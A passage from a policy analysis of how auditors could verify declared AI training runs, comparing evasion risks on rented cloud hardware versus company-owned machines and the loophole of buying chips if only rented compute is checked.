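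The proposal's lower level of reporting fails when a company uses hardware it operates itself, because no company will reliably report itself. The host government could still have a duty to report to an international inspector, but if it reported nothing, it might be complicit or might have lacked the staff to notice a violation.

### Rented hardware

On rented hardware, the customer is more likely than the provider to start a deception, because it has the model to hide and can act through a company with little to lose. The provider is more likely to contribute by failing to ask questions. An auditor can reasonably begin by testing the customer's account against the provider's billing and allocation records, then check a sample of those records against payments and power readings.

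The presumption that the customer is the likelier evader should weaken as the two companies' interests converge. If the customer accounts for a large share of the provider's revenue, if the provider owns part of the customer, or if their government wants the run kept secret, the auditor should examine the provider as closely as the customer. On a dedicated site where the customer runs the scheduler, the auditor should be as suspicious of the job history as of the declaration.

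### Self-operated hardware

When a company trains on its own machines, it is the only possible evader apart from a rogue employee, and it has the best chance of succeeding. Google and Meta are not necessarily more dishonest than a company that rents. Their size exposes them to enormous fines, and a frontier run involves many employees who could report evasion. But nobody with an opposing interest keeps separate records of the run, so their internal logs deserve less weight than a cloud provider's records of an unrelated customer. Auditors should concentrate outside sensors, early hash commitments and protected interviews at these sites.

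Developers can also switch between renting hardware and owning it. The chips for a 90-day training run at the EU's threshold would cost about $98 million, excluding the building and power supply. If regulators required strict checks only for rented hardware, a determined evader with that much money could buy its own.
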